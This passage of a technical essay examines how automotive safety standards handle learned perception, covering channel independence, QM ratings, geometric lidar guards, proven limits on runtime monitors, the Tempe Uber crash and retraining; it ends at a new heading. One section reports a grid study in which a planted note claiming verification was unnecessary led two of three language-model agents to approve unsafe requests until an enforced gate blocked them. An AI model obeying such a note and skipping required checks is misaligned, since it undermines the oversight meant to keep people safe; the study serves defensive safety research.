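ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer split an ASIL D requirement into B(D) + B(D) between independent elements that can each meet it alone, but it sets no numerical threshold for independence. Evidence of independence comes from dependent failure analysis, which for two learned channels should look for shared causes well beyond chips and power supplies.

| What the channels might share | What an assessor could ask for |
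|---|---|
| Sensors | Different kinds of sensor, tested together in fog, glare and rain |
| Training data and labels | Separately collected scenes; separate labelling instructions |
| Starting weights | Records showing that neither network was built from the same pretrained model |
| Tools and people | Different training software; separate development and test teams |
| Idea of what to detect | Independent review of the categories, including unusual people and vehicles |
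| Hard scenes | Measured misses by both channels, checked against a separate record |

Much of this follows Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, who advise developers not to assume independence and to estimate failure correlation from experiments where possible. The first five rows list evidence similar to what engineers already collect for conventional software. The dispute is about the last row, because the standard does not clearly require it.

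Supporters of B(D) + B(D) can point out that assessors accept the split for hand-written software without measured failure rates, even though Knight and Leveson showed that hand-written versions fail together. They can argue that it is therefore inconsistent to demand proof of independence only from neural networks. They can also read the condition that each element meets the requirement alone as referring to the element's task. For example, a camera network and a lidar network can each detect people and trigger the brakes without the other.

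Opponents reply that the two cases differ. The developers of a hand-written software element correct every fault they know about, so the second element protects against faults that may not exist. A perception network still has known errors when it goes into service, and the second network has to catch them routinely. A network that misses one person in 1,000 does not meet an ASIL D requirement to detect people. Its misses are also mostly functional insufficiencies, which ISO 26262 does not cover. Two networks could therefore pass a dependent failure analysis that covers malfunctions and still both miss the same person behind a van.

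The opponents have the stronger case as long as nobody has measured how often the channels miss the same person. Bloomfield and Rushby rate a single world model built from diverse learned perception as only "weakly assured", a term they associate with failure rates of around 10⁻³, so the safety claim still rests on a conventional backup. A manufacturer that wants some credit for a learned channel could try C(D) + A(D), assigning C(D) to a conventional channel and A(D) to the network. This is closer to Littlewood and Rushby's pairing because the simpler channel carries more of the requirement, but the conventional channel still has to be able to detect the person by itself.

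## Fourth view: analyse the hazard whatever the component's rating

A car can hurt people even when every part works as designed. Engineers who hold the fourth view therefore conclude that a component's hazards should be analysed whatever its rating. They want a second analysis in addition to the malfunction analysis that produces the QM rating. It would start from what the car might do and cover every component, including those rated QM.

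### Functional insufficiency in ISO 21448

The second analysis has its own standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms. ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and covers departures from it.

A functional insufficiency takes one of two forms. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, and an insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for. Either can stay harmless until a triggering condition, such as fog, exposes it. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a car following a truck with sheets of ice on it. The car's sensors can barely detect the ice, so the car does not drop back, which is a performance insufficiency.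 When the ice falls, the car swerves into an occupied lane because its designers specified that response, which is an insufficiency of specification. Haworth's planner, which delays the guard without failing, might also have an insufficiency of specification if nobody had specified a limit on its memory traffic.

ISO 21448 has no ASILs, and its test for further analysis is much simpler than the ASIL table. Analysts check only whether severity or controllability is zero, ignoring exposure. If either is zero, they document the evidence. Otherwise, they must set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. All 36 combinations in the ASIL table have a severity and a controllability of at least 1, so all of them need a criterion, including the 18 rated QM.

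Putze and colleagues find no justification in the standard for dropping exposure, and say that dropping it can be seen as a regression from the ASIL scheme. The test stops analysts from dismissing a hazard because it is rare, but it gives them little help in deciding which hazards to study first.

An acceptance criterion can be qualitative. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), suggests comparing an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system with a gust of wind that drivers are known to handle. For a quantitative criterion, an annex to the final standard gives a formula, which in simpler symbols is

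A = R × P(situation) × P(no control) × P(harm)

A is the tolerable rate of harm and R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone, that nobody brings it under control, and that harm of the given severity follows. Engineers solve for R and then calculate the test hours needed, again about 3/R for 95% confidence.

Putze and colleagues object that several behaviours can lead to the same harm, so engineers have to add up their contributions. They also point out that the probabilities depend on the system being tested. A car that prefers motorways, for example, will follow trucks more often.

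### A hands-off feature on the wrong road

Abbaspour and colleagues, at the chip company Qualcomm, worked through both analyses for a motorway feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It is Level 2 on SAE's driving automation scale, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Learned perception helps decide whether the car is on a motorway.

In their scenario, the car is on a similar road close to a motorway. The perception software wrongly places it on the motorway, the car offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

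| | Functional safety analysis | ISO 21448 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S2 | S2 |
| Exposure | E2 | Not used |
| Controllability | C2 | C2 |
| Result | QM, no safe state needed | Assessment of remaining risk required |
| Reason | Driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe | Severity and controllability are both above zero |

They traced the hazard to a possible flaw in what the network had learned. To mitigate it, they required the system to use diverse sensing to keep the feature on its permitted roads. From this they derived more detailed requirements, including one to combine satellite positioning, cameras and radar. The software must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

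Abbaspour and colleagues present these requirements as a proof of concept, and the numbers need revision. One requires the detector to classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five scores a second, the detector produces 180,000 scores in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 false classifications, far more than the one that the second limit permits.

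Even one error in ten hours means one error every 1,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour. The paper's example target is at most one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. If every error were of the dangerous kind, at least 999 out of 1,000 would have to pass without such an event, and much of that would depend on the driver.

Abbaspour and colleagues analyse the case without field measurements. They do not report how often any car offers the feature on the wrong road, and they assume for the sake of the example that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. The case shows that a hazard rated QM can still need mitigation, but not that this hazard is common.

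### How far the QM rating depends on the driver

The reason given for the QM rating is that the driver is responsible. But ISO 26262's controllability class concerns whether people can avoid the harm, and a driver can be responsible for a situation without being able to control it. Abbaspour and colleagues note that drivers may not know which road conditions the feature needs.

S2, E2 and C2 do give QM, but if an analyst decides that hands-off drivers react too slowly and assigns C3, the rating rises to ASIL A. Controllability is also hard to judge. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that perform hazard analysis, identifies misjudged controllability as one of two recurring errors and notes that a single such error can change the ASIL.

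The wrong-road case is especially hard for a driver because the car gives no warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls this a silent failure, in which the system has misread the road and so does not ask the driver to take over. The paper cites experimental evidence that drivers brake later and take over less well after silent failures than when driving manually.

Experiments can also make drivers look more capable than they would be on the road. In every automated trial in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the simulated car would hit a motorcycle unless the participant intervened. The researchers had warned participants that the system might cause collisions. Someone who has used the feature for months without trouble is likely to be less alert, so the success rate of forewarned drivers would be a weak basis for a C2 rating.

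ISO 21448 gives inattention while using a Level 2 system as an example of what developers have to consider. A manufacturer can therefore assume an attentive driver in the first analysis but have to plan for an inattentive one in the second. The driver also affects the numbers in the second analysis. Suppose the tolerable rate of serious injury is 10⁻⁸ per hour, one wrong activation in ten leads to a dangerous situation, and one uncontrolled situation in ten causes a serious injury.

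| Driver fails to regain control | Tolerable rate of wrong activation | Test hours without one, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 |
| 1 time in 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 1.5 million |
| Always, or there is no driver | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million |

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system and explains why the usual division works when there is a driver. If a lane-keeping system wrenches the wheel, even a driver holding it cannot control the car, so the limit on steering force needs ASIL D. The limiter can be simple because it does not need to perceive the road. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the rest of the system is usually rated QM, and engineers use ISO 21448 to set its performance target, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours.

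At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car asks for help, and BMW's engineers conclude that this division no longer works. In their example, the car is following another vehicle in a traffic jam when that vehicle steers around a stopped car that partly blocks the lane. They assume that this happens once in 50 hours, that the car will crash if it does not react, and that one crash in ten is fatal. To keep fatal crashes from this cause below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the car may fail to react in at most one encounter in two million:

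10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

When nobody is ready to intervene, the event is rated S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B. The example design uses three neural-network channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, and brakes when two of them agree. ISO 26262 allows decomposition only if each channel can meet the safety requirement alone. None of them can, so each keeps ASIL B. The figures are illustrative, but they show how removing the driver shifts the safety requirement onto perception.

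At Levels 4 and 5, the car has to manage without a driver altogether. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that controllability cannot be applied directly there. They propose supplementary evidence in two parts. T, from 0 to 3, grades how reliably the car can hand over to its fallback, and P grades how well other road users can anticipate the car. They combine the two as

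C = min(3, T + penalty)

The penalty is 0 for the two best grades of P, 1 for the next and 2 for the worst. For a predictable car whose fallback can only stop in its lane (T2), the result is C2. Using C2 in the ASIL table would lower a hazard at S3 and E4 from ASIL D to ASIL C.

Shinde and colleagues do not want the result to replace the standard's own classification, and they generally prohibit counting the same fallback twice. The manufacturer of the car with the planner and the guard already relies on the controlled stop to meet the ASIL D requirement, so it cannot also use that stop to argue for a lower ASIL.

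### The reply from functional safety practice

Functional safety engineers can fairly reply that a QM rating never meant that a component was harmless. ISO 21448 describes itself and ISO 26262 as complementary, so a team that stops its safety analysis once a component is rated QM has misused ISO 26262.

The terminology makes the mistake easy. Salay and colleagues wrote in 2017 that an element assigned QM "does not require safety management", which is reasonable within ISO 26262 but misleading outside it. People also disagree about whether QM is an ASIL. In OMG's *RAAML-37* (2021), an issue report on a safety modelling language, a reviewer pointed out that the language classed QM as an ASIL, contrary to ISO 26262. The maintainers changed nothing because the standard's own table also lists QM among the ASILs.

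The two analyses can share much of their work. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a report for the US road safety regulator, combine them in one process. Both analyses use the same system definition, hazard search and, in general, safety goals. Analysts then assign ASILs and look for failures in the functional safety branch, while in the other branch they look for triggering conditions and change the function to reduce the risk.

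Regulation also supports joint use in some cases. According to Putze and colleagues, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448.

After this reply, little disagreement remains about what the standards require. The dispute is now about practice, and Abbaspour and colleagues do not measure how often QM is misread. BMW's engineers object to the separation itself. A software bug, a flipped memory bit and a misclassified object can all make a car brake for no reason, so the engineers first assess the unwanted braking without considering its cause. They then use a single safety concept for faults and performance limits, because keeping two concepts consistent takes extra work and can leave gaps in responsibility. Their argument is strongest for cars without an attentive driver, where the same perception software has to meet requirements for both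 faults and performance limits.

### What this adds to a guard and a partition

Suppose low sun washes out a red traffic light, and the planner proposes to drive on at 10 metres per second. The junction is empty, so the guard finds no obstacle within its limits and approves the path. Another car then arrives from the side. The partition has held and the guard has met its requirements, so neither the interference tests nor the search for malfunctions would reveal the problem.

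In the second analysis, engineers would record low sun as a triggering condition and look for a remedy, such as giving the guard a map of junctions, keeping the car off certain routes at certain hours, or setting a requirement for how reliably the planner detects red lights. A requirement on the planner would bring it under ISO/PAS 8800 and that standard's evidence requirements. The planner would still be QM under ISO 26262, so the partition would still be necessary. The analysis also applies to the guard, whose radar can have insufficiencies too.

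The second analysis is only as good as the search for triggering conditions. By analysis alone, without simulation or testing, Becker and colleagues found 59 related to system limitations and 22 related to foreseeable misuse for a generic Level 3 motorway system, and listed 126 possible mitigation measures. The experts they interviewed thought developers were unlikely ever to find every unsafe scenario. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), the standard has general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding insufficiencies of specification. Putze and colleagues add that a manufacturer may assess all the risks qualitatively, so compliance does not guarantee that anyone has estimated a failure rate.

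### Who owns the risk of a component delivered as QM

Carmakers often buy perception software from suppliers. Aptiv, a large supplier, writes in *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?* that the carmaker typically carries out the hazard analysis, and does so for features of the whole vehicle, not for components. A supplier that delivers a component as QM is therefore describing how it developed the component, and usually cannot say what harm the component could do in a particular car.

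Suppose a supplier sells the same road detector to two carmakers. One uses it in a Level 2 feature with a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, and the other uses it at Level 3. The second carmaker cannot rely on the QM rating from the first carmaker's analysis, because that rating depends on a driver supervising the system.

The carmaker is best placed to take responsibility for the risk, since it decides where the feature works and what the driver has to do. But the supplier knows which roads were rare in the training data and what changed in the latest version. ISO 21448 has sub-clauses on development shared between companies and on elements developed without a particular vehicle in mind, but the companies still have to agree on the details. At a minimum, the supplier should disclose known insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and the carmaker should disclose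 what it assumes about the driver. The contract should also state who monitors the component in use and who repeats the analysis when either side changes something. A carmaker that cannot get this information has to find the component's limits through its own tests, or use a guard that stays safe whatever those limits are.

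## Whether a guard can judge without relying on learned perception

A guard needs reliable information about the car's surroundings to keep the car safe whatever the planner proposes. Conventional instruments can measure a drone's position or a car's speed, but on a public road the guard must also locate people, vehicles and debris that no map contains. Developers usually use a neural network to find them. If the guard relies on that network, the safety claim again depends on a learned component, which the first view was meant to avoid. The second view is based on the belief that this dependence is unavoidable, and supporters of the third accept it and add more channels.

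### Finding obstacles by geometry

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), from the University of Illinois, presents the most developed counterexample, a guard whose obstacle detector involves no learning. The detector does not have to tell a van from a skip, because to avoid hitting an object, a car needs to know only how far away it is and which stretch of road it blocks. The guard compares its own list of obstacles with the list from the car's neural network, and brakes if the network has missed one that the car could hit.

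The detector uses a lidar whose lasers are stacked at different angles, so each direction gives a column of points running outwards along the road. An existing method called Depth Clustering calculates the slope between neighbouring points in the column. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and jumps where a beam hits something upright. The method marks an obstacle wherever the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

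Suppose two neighbouring beams hit the back of a parked car. The line between those two points is vertical, at 90 degrees, and the road in front is at 0. The slope changes from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold. The method therefore cannot classify the car as road. This argument covers every upright obstacle that two beams hit, and it needs no test images. If only one beam hits an obstacle, the argument holds only under an extra condition on the angle.

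Beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to be sure of detection. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), by the same group, turned this into a simple bound:

y ≥ kx + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and where it sits on the car. For the 64-laser lidar in Waymo's public dataset, mounted about 2.2 metres up, the height needed stayed below half a metre out to the sensor's 75-metre range.

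### From a height to a speed limit

Once a regulator sets the smallest obstacle that a car must avoid, the bound gives the distance at which the guard is sure to detect it. The car then has to be slow enough to stop within that distance. If a is the braking rate, L the delay before braking and D the distance available for stopping, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues calculated the speed limit for a simulated car with a 32-laser lidar. They used a braking rate of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds, a safety margin of 0.1 metres and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, such as the back of a saloon car. The limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. That speed implies a stopping distance D of about 21.1 metres, so with the margin added, the guard is sure to detect the obstacle from 21.2 metres away. The lidar's range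 is 100 metres, so the gaps between its beams set the speed limit.

These constants are optimistic. In the researchers' measurements, the detector and the fault check took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds respectively, which exceeds the assumed delay. Correcting this lowers the limit only to 17.4 metres per second. The braking rate matters more. The table repeats the calculation for the car with the planner, using the braking example's values of 5 metres per second squared, 0.4 seconds and a 2-metre gap. It also applies the researchers' rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold.

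| Conditions | Sure detection range | Limit with the published constants | Limit for the car with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 21.2 m | 17.7 m/s | 12.0 m/s |
| Haze | 10 m | 12.1 m/s | 7.2 m/s |
| Dense fog | 1 m | 3.6 m/s | Must not move |

A better lidar would allow a much higher speed. If the guard could rely on the full 75 metres of the Waymo sensor, the car with the planner could travel at about 25 metres per second in clear air.

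The researchers also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car might have hit. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a miss. They attributed 153 to labels that did not fit the object and 10 to the detector splitting one vehicle into two boxes. The result agrees with the geometry but would be weak evidence alone. Even if all the obstacles were independent, no misses in 7,565 would support only a claim that the detector misses fewer than about one in 2,500. The evidence is weaker than that because many of the obstacles were the same object in successive frames.

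In simulation, the car's neural network was made to miss a stopped vehicle ahead at various speeds and distances. Below 17.71 metres per second, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked as soon as the test began.

### What the lidar guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to stationary obstacles, and by extension to those moving away. It does not cover a child running into the road. It also depends on laser light returning from the first solid object it hits, so smoke, rain, and very reflective or transparent surfaces can invalidate the guarantee. The bound also requires a minimum obstacle height, which a person lying down may not reach.

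The proof covers only the step that separates road from obstacles. The complete detector then filters out noise and groups points into objects, which reduces false alarms but could also discard a real obstacle. An assessor would need evidence for those steps too.

The detector cannot classify objects, so it cannot help with a red light or a stop sign. The guard can only brake to a full stop, and it does so only for obstacles that the neural network missed. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. If the network detects the deer, the guard leaves control to the planner, even if the planner then hits the deer, because that might be better than swerving into traffic and the guard cannot compare the two. The guard in the car with the planner also checks the proposed path, so it would need further rules for such cases.

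### Letting the guard use some of the AI's outputs

A guard that cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in may stop for a vehicle parked safely beside the road. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the guard use selected neural network outputs to avoid such stops. They acknowledge that safety standards normally prohibit this, so their contribution is a proof of when it does not weaken the original guarantee.

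They draw the car's software as a graph, with arrows from each function to the functions that use its output and can inherit its faults. They then classify each learned function by its relation to the obstacle network that the guard backs up.

| Class | Relation to the obstacle network | Example | May the guard use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No path of arrows joins them in either direction | Lane detector | Yes, the guarantee against missed obstacles holds while this function is correct |
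| Upstream | Its output feeds the obstacle network | Image preparation | No, a single fault could defeat both the network and the guard |
| Downstream | It uses the obstacle network's output | Planner | Excluded without a full analysis, because the link would create a loop |

The condition on independent functions carries much of the weight. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error makes the car act unsafely, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the guard. If the lane detector and the obstacle network are both wrong, the chance of an unsafe action is

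- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no guard
- f₁ with the original guard
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with a guard that uses the lane detector

With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, these are 82%, 10% and 46%. In this case, the new link provides much less protection than the original guard.

Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails, and that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. The comparison is generous to lane detection, because brake manufacturers can supply evidence that a lane network's developers cannot. "Independent" here also means only that neither function uses the other's output. Low sun could still cause both to fail, and the end-to-end network in their tests computes lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. The safety lost by linking the two functions depends on how often both are wrong at once,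 which also determines how strong the case for diverse channels is. Under ISO 26262, a lane estimate that determines whether the guard brakes would also take on the guard's ASIL D requirement.

The guard can also send the planner the constraint that an unsafe proposal violated, such as the position of an obstacle, so that the planner can try again. The guard checks the new proposal and brakes if that fails too. This is safe if the guard's check never passes an unsafe action and a safe action is always available, because the planner gains no authority.

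The researchers tested the two directions separately, in different simulators. In the CARLA driving simulator, they made the network miss a parked obstacle and ran each design ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unguarded car crashed every time and both guards always stopped the car in time. When it was in the next lane, no car crashed. The unguarded car finished its route in all ten runs, the car with the original guard finished in one, and the car whose guard had lane information finished in seven, because that guard eased off the accelerator instead of braking. In nuPlan, a simulator whose planner can accept constraints, the car finished 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

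These small tests used stationary obstacles, working sensors and, in CARLA, clear daylight, and they assumed that the lane estimates were correct. They show how much useful driving the lane information can recover, but they did not measure the risk it adds.

### A limit that applies to every guard

Better software cannot fully remove the trade-off between missed hazards and false stops. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved a limit that applies to both conventional and learned guards. Their second theorem concerns an action that is safe in one situation and unsafe in another.

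Suppose the lidar detects something low on the road ahead that could be an empty cardboard box or a crouching child. Driving on is acceptable only if it is a box. Let α be the guard's chance of approving an unsafe action when it is a child, and β its chance of refusing to drive on when it is a box. Let δ measure how well the guard's data can tell the two apart. It is the largest difference that any yes-or-no test of the data could show between them. If the best test flags 70% of children and 40% of boxes, δ is 0.3. The theorem is

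α + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof starts with a guard that approves continued driving in at most a fraction α of cases where the object is a child. The data for a box differ from the data for a child by at most δ, so the guard can approve continued driving in at most α + δ of cases where the object is a box. It therefore refuses in at least 1 − α − δ of those cases.

If δ is 0.3 and the guard may approve driving in no more than 1% of cases where the object ahead is a child, it has to refuse in at least 69% of cases where the object is a box, whatever rules it uses. To approve in only one in a million cases with a child and refuse in only 5% of cases with a box, the guard needs data with a δ of about 0.95.

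Even that is only a minimum. Suppose the guard measures one quantity with normally distributed errors, and the two situations differ by 3.9 standard deviations, so δ is about 0.95. If the guard is allowed one wrong approval in a million, the best possible test still refuses for about 80% of boxes.

Taking more readings can increase δ, but slowly. If readings have independent normal errors and differ by d standard deviations between the situations, n readings give δ of at most d√n / 2. When d is 0.1, taking a hundred readings instead of one raises this limit from 0.05 to 0.5. At ten readings a second, the car with the planner would travel 100 metres while collecting them. If a radar returns exactly the same signal for a man beside a metal barrier as for the barrier alone, δ stays at zero however many readings it takes.

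Wan and colleagues describe three ways to operate safely despite the limit. Designers can exclude the dangerous situation in advance, for example by fencing children out of a depot. The guard can approve only actions that are safe in both situations, such as slowing down and steering around the object. If no such action exists, the guard can start the fallback. Perception Simplex takes this third approach and brakes for any obstacle its network missed. It therefore does not have to distinguish a box from a child, but it makes unnecessary stops.

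The theorem also clarifies the disagreement about learned perception. A neural network that reads the same lidar points as the geometric detector has the same δ, because learning cannot add information that the points lack. A camera can raise δ by recording colour and texture, but no conventional method reliably detects a child in an image. A guard therefore needs learned perception when it cannot operate usefully without information that only a learned component can extract.

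### Agreement based on shared evidence

A guard with sound rules can also fail because its data is clear but wrong. Xia (2026) studied this problem in simulated electricity networks in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*. An AI agent proposes letting solar installations export more power, and a separate program, the gate, uses a physical model to check that the voltage will stay within limits. The agent and the gate usually share the same measurements and network records. If these are false, the gate approves the agent's mistake, and their agreement adds almost no evidence that the proposal is safe.

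The tests used 1,654 requests that would bring the network close to its voltage limit. When false data reached the shared measurements, the usual gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, despite its statistical checks for bad data. A gate that also read independent meters approved 3.1%, but it rejected 22% of safe requests when the data were sound. All of those requests were within 1% of the limit, so the rejection rate would probably be lower in ordinary operation.

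Making the usual gate stricter was a poor substitute. With a 1% safety margin, it still approved 22% of the unsafe requests and rejected every safe one. Requesting the readings again from the compromised source also barely helped. Even the independent gate approved 20% of unsafe requests in a separate test where an attacker tailored the false data to it.

Adding the independent readings to the shared estimate let the false data outweigh them. With both methods tuned to reject the same share of safe requests, the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests this way, against 8% when it checked the voltage directly from the meters. For the car, this is a reason to let the guard's radar trigger a stop by itself. If engineers merge the radar with the network's model of the road, a confident error in the model could overrule it.

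Records can also be a shared source of error. When the network records listed a solar installation on the wrong electrical phase, the meters took their label from those records, and the gate with independent readings still approved 12% of the unsafe requests. A car whose planner and guard use the same map has a similar weakness, because two different sensors will not necessarily reveal a junction that the map omits.

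Xia also put language models in the role of the agent. The models usually checked the independent meters available to them without being told to, and none of their decisions caused a violation in the basic false-data tests. But a note claiming verification was unnecessary led two of the three models to approve unsafe requests, which an enforced gate then blocked. An agent's tendency to check the meters is therefore useful, but it does not replace a check the agent cannot skip.

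### False stops and the Tempe crash

Engineers have a strong incentive to weaken a guard that stops too often. The March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the danger. An Uber test car kept reclassifying a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and then killed her. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes the rest of the sequence.

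The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company told investigators it did this because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Instead, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, or about 17 metres per second.

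Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when it recognised the emergency. If it had immediately braked at its own limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 8 metres per second. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 15 metres per second. So even without the one-second delay, the measures against harsh or mistaken braking had removed most of the protection.

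The Volvo also had its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the automated system drove. Fortune (2018), citing NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that the company wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", but the final report attributes the decision to possible interference between the Volvo's radar and Uber's own. The crash is therefore firm evidence that worry about false alarms led to the braking delay, but weaker evidence that the same worry led Uber to disable the Volvo's system.

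Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy by switching that system off without fully replacing it, although it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Uber later changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together, and allowed its own system to brake hard to lessen an unavoidable impact.

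False alarms worry engineers because guards make so many decisions. A guard that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly stops the car once in a million decisions, each car makes a false stop about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 360 false stops a day, some on motorways.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

One proposed compromise lets the guard use a neural network but adds a monitor that flags inputs unlike the network's training data. The monitor scores how unfamiliar each image is, for instance by measuring how much several networks disagree about it, and the car slows down or stops when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but causes more false alarms. Bansal and colleagues point out that such methods can flag unreliable outputs but do not provide a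 guarantee.

A monitor's usefulness depends on how many of the network's misses it fails to flag and how often it raises false alarms. If the network misses one person in 1,000 and the monitor flags 90% of the images in which that happens, the combined miss rate falls to one in 10,000. If the monitor also flags 1% of ordinary images, it raises about 360 false alarms an hour at ten images a second. Requiring ten alarms in a row would remove many of them, but it would delay the response by a second, as Uber's rule did.

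The grid study measured false alarms and misses for a related monitor, a statistical test for inconsistent measurements. On sound data, Xia's test raised false alarms 0.3% of the time, but in the false-data tests the gate that included it approved 95% of unsafe requests. A low false alarm rate is therefore little evidence of a low miss rate. The figures do not carry over to cameras, whose errors are rarely deliberate, but they are a reason to test a monitor on kinds of abnormal data its designers did not expect. Even a 0.3% false alarm rate would mean 108 false alarms an hour at ten images a second.

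A monitor also checks for unfamiliar images, which are not necessarily the ones the network gets wrong. A network can miss a man beside a parked van in an ordinary street, yet correctly handle a strange-looking lorry. To count the monitor in a safety argument, developers would have to measure how often it flags the network's errors.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A manufacturer could gather some of the missing evidence without putting anyone at risk by running a complete geometric guard, including its filters, in shadow mode across a fleet and logging each stop it would have made. Engineers could then use later sensor data to check whether the obstacle was real. If 1,000 cars each drove ten hours a day for three days without a false stop, that would show, at 95% confidence, that false stops happen less than once in 10,000 hours. The result would apply only to the roads and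 weather of those three days, so the test would have to continue through fog, rain and snow.

Misses are harder to count. As with a joint test of two channels, the manufacturer needs millions of encounters and a separate record of what was there. The encounters should include people who are moving, lying down or partly hidden. The same record would show how often the lane detector and the obstacle network fail together, the figure missing from the case for Synergistic Simplex. Researchers would also need to extend the lidar proof to moving obstacles, or replace it with a limit on the vehicle's speed near places where people could step out.

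Engineers can also estimate δ by training a classifier on the guard's sensor data to separate harmless objects from dangerous ones. If it flagged 99.9% of the dangerous objects and 0.5% of the harmless ones, δ would be at least 0.994. If it performed poorly, the result would be less informative, because a better classifier might still succeed.

A geometric guard can judge collisions without learned perception if it rarely misses anything and rarely stops without reason at the speeds the vehicle needs. This seems most likely for slow vehicles in depots and warehouses. If only learned classification brings false stops down to a tolerable rate, the safety argument has to include evidence for the classifier. In either case, a lidar cannot distinguish a red light from a green one by shape, so to handle traffic lights the guard needs a camera and a component that can recognize the signal, or lights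 that transmit their state to the car.

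## Whether the safety argument survives retraining and repeated proposals

If the safety claim rests on the guard and the fallback, a manufacturer should be able to retrain the planner, or replace it with another company's, without repeating the safety argument. Wan and colleagues call this promise "separation". It appeals to manufacturers because learned components change too often to recertify the whole system with each version.

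A fleet of 1,000 cars would need eight years to support a claim of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Those eight years start again with each version, so a company that retrains its planner every month could never finish. If the claim rests on a guard that stays the same, the company can release the new planner as soon as it drives well enough.

### What the standards require after a change

IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before developers modify safety software, to work out how a change to one component will affect the others. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, report that inadequate analyses have delayed products by months or even years, and that assessors have refused to approve other products. They also found that the standards give no guidance on how to carry out or document the analysis.

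The 61508 Association's *CASS Guide 508* (2023) lists what an assessor should look for in a software change. The change request states the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. An impact analysis identifies the affected software and the tests needed. If the change affects functional safety, developers return to an earlier phase of development and work forward from there. They verify the changed modules and any others the change affects, revalidate the complete system, and run regression tests. Part 8 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, has a similar process. According to Synopsys' *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development*, ISO 26262 also calls for an impact analysis when a team reuses an existing element.

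Retraining fits this process badly because it can alter every weight in the planner at once, whereas an engineer who changes one line of the guard can list the functions that depend on it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that retraining also leaves no documentation of the change that could directly support verification.

Retraining a guarded planner can change how much protection the guard provides, even if the guard's code stays the same. The analysis could still be short if engineers argued only that the new weights cannot affect the guard's code, data or timing, but that argument would not show that functional safety is unaffected.

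### Training a controller behind an unchanged monitor

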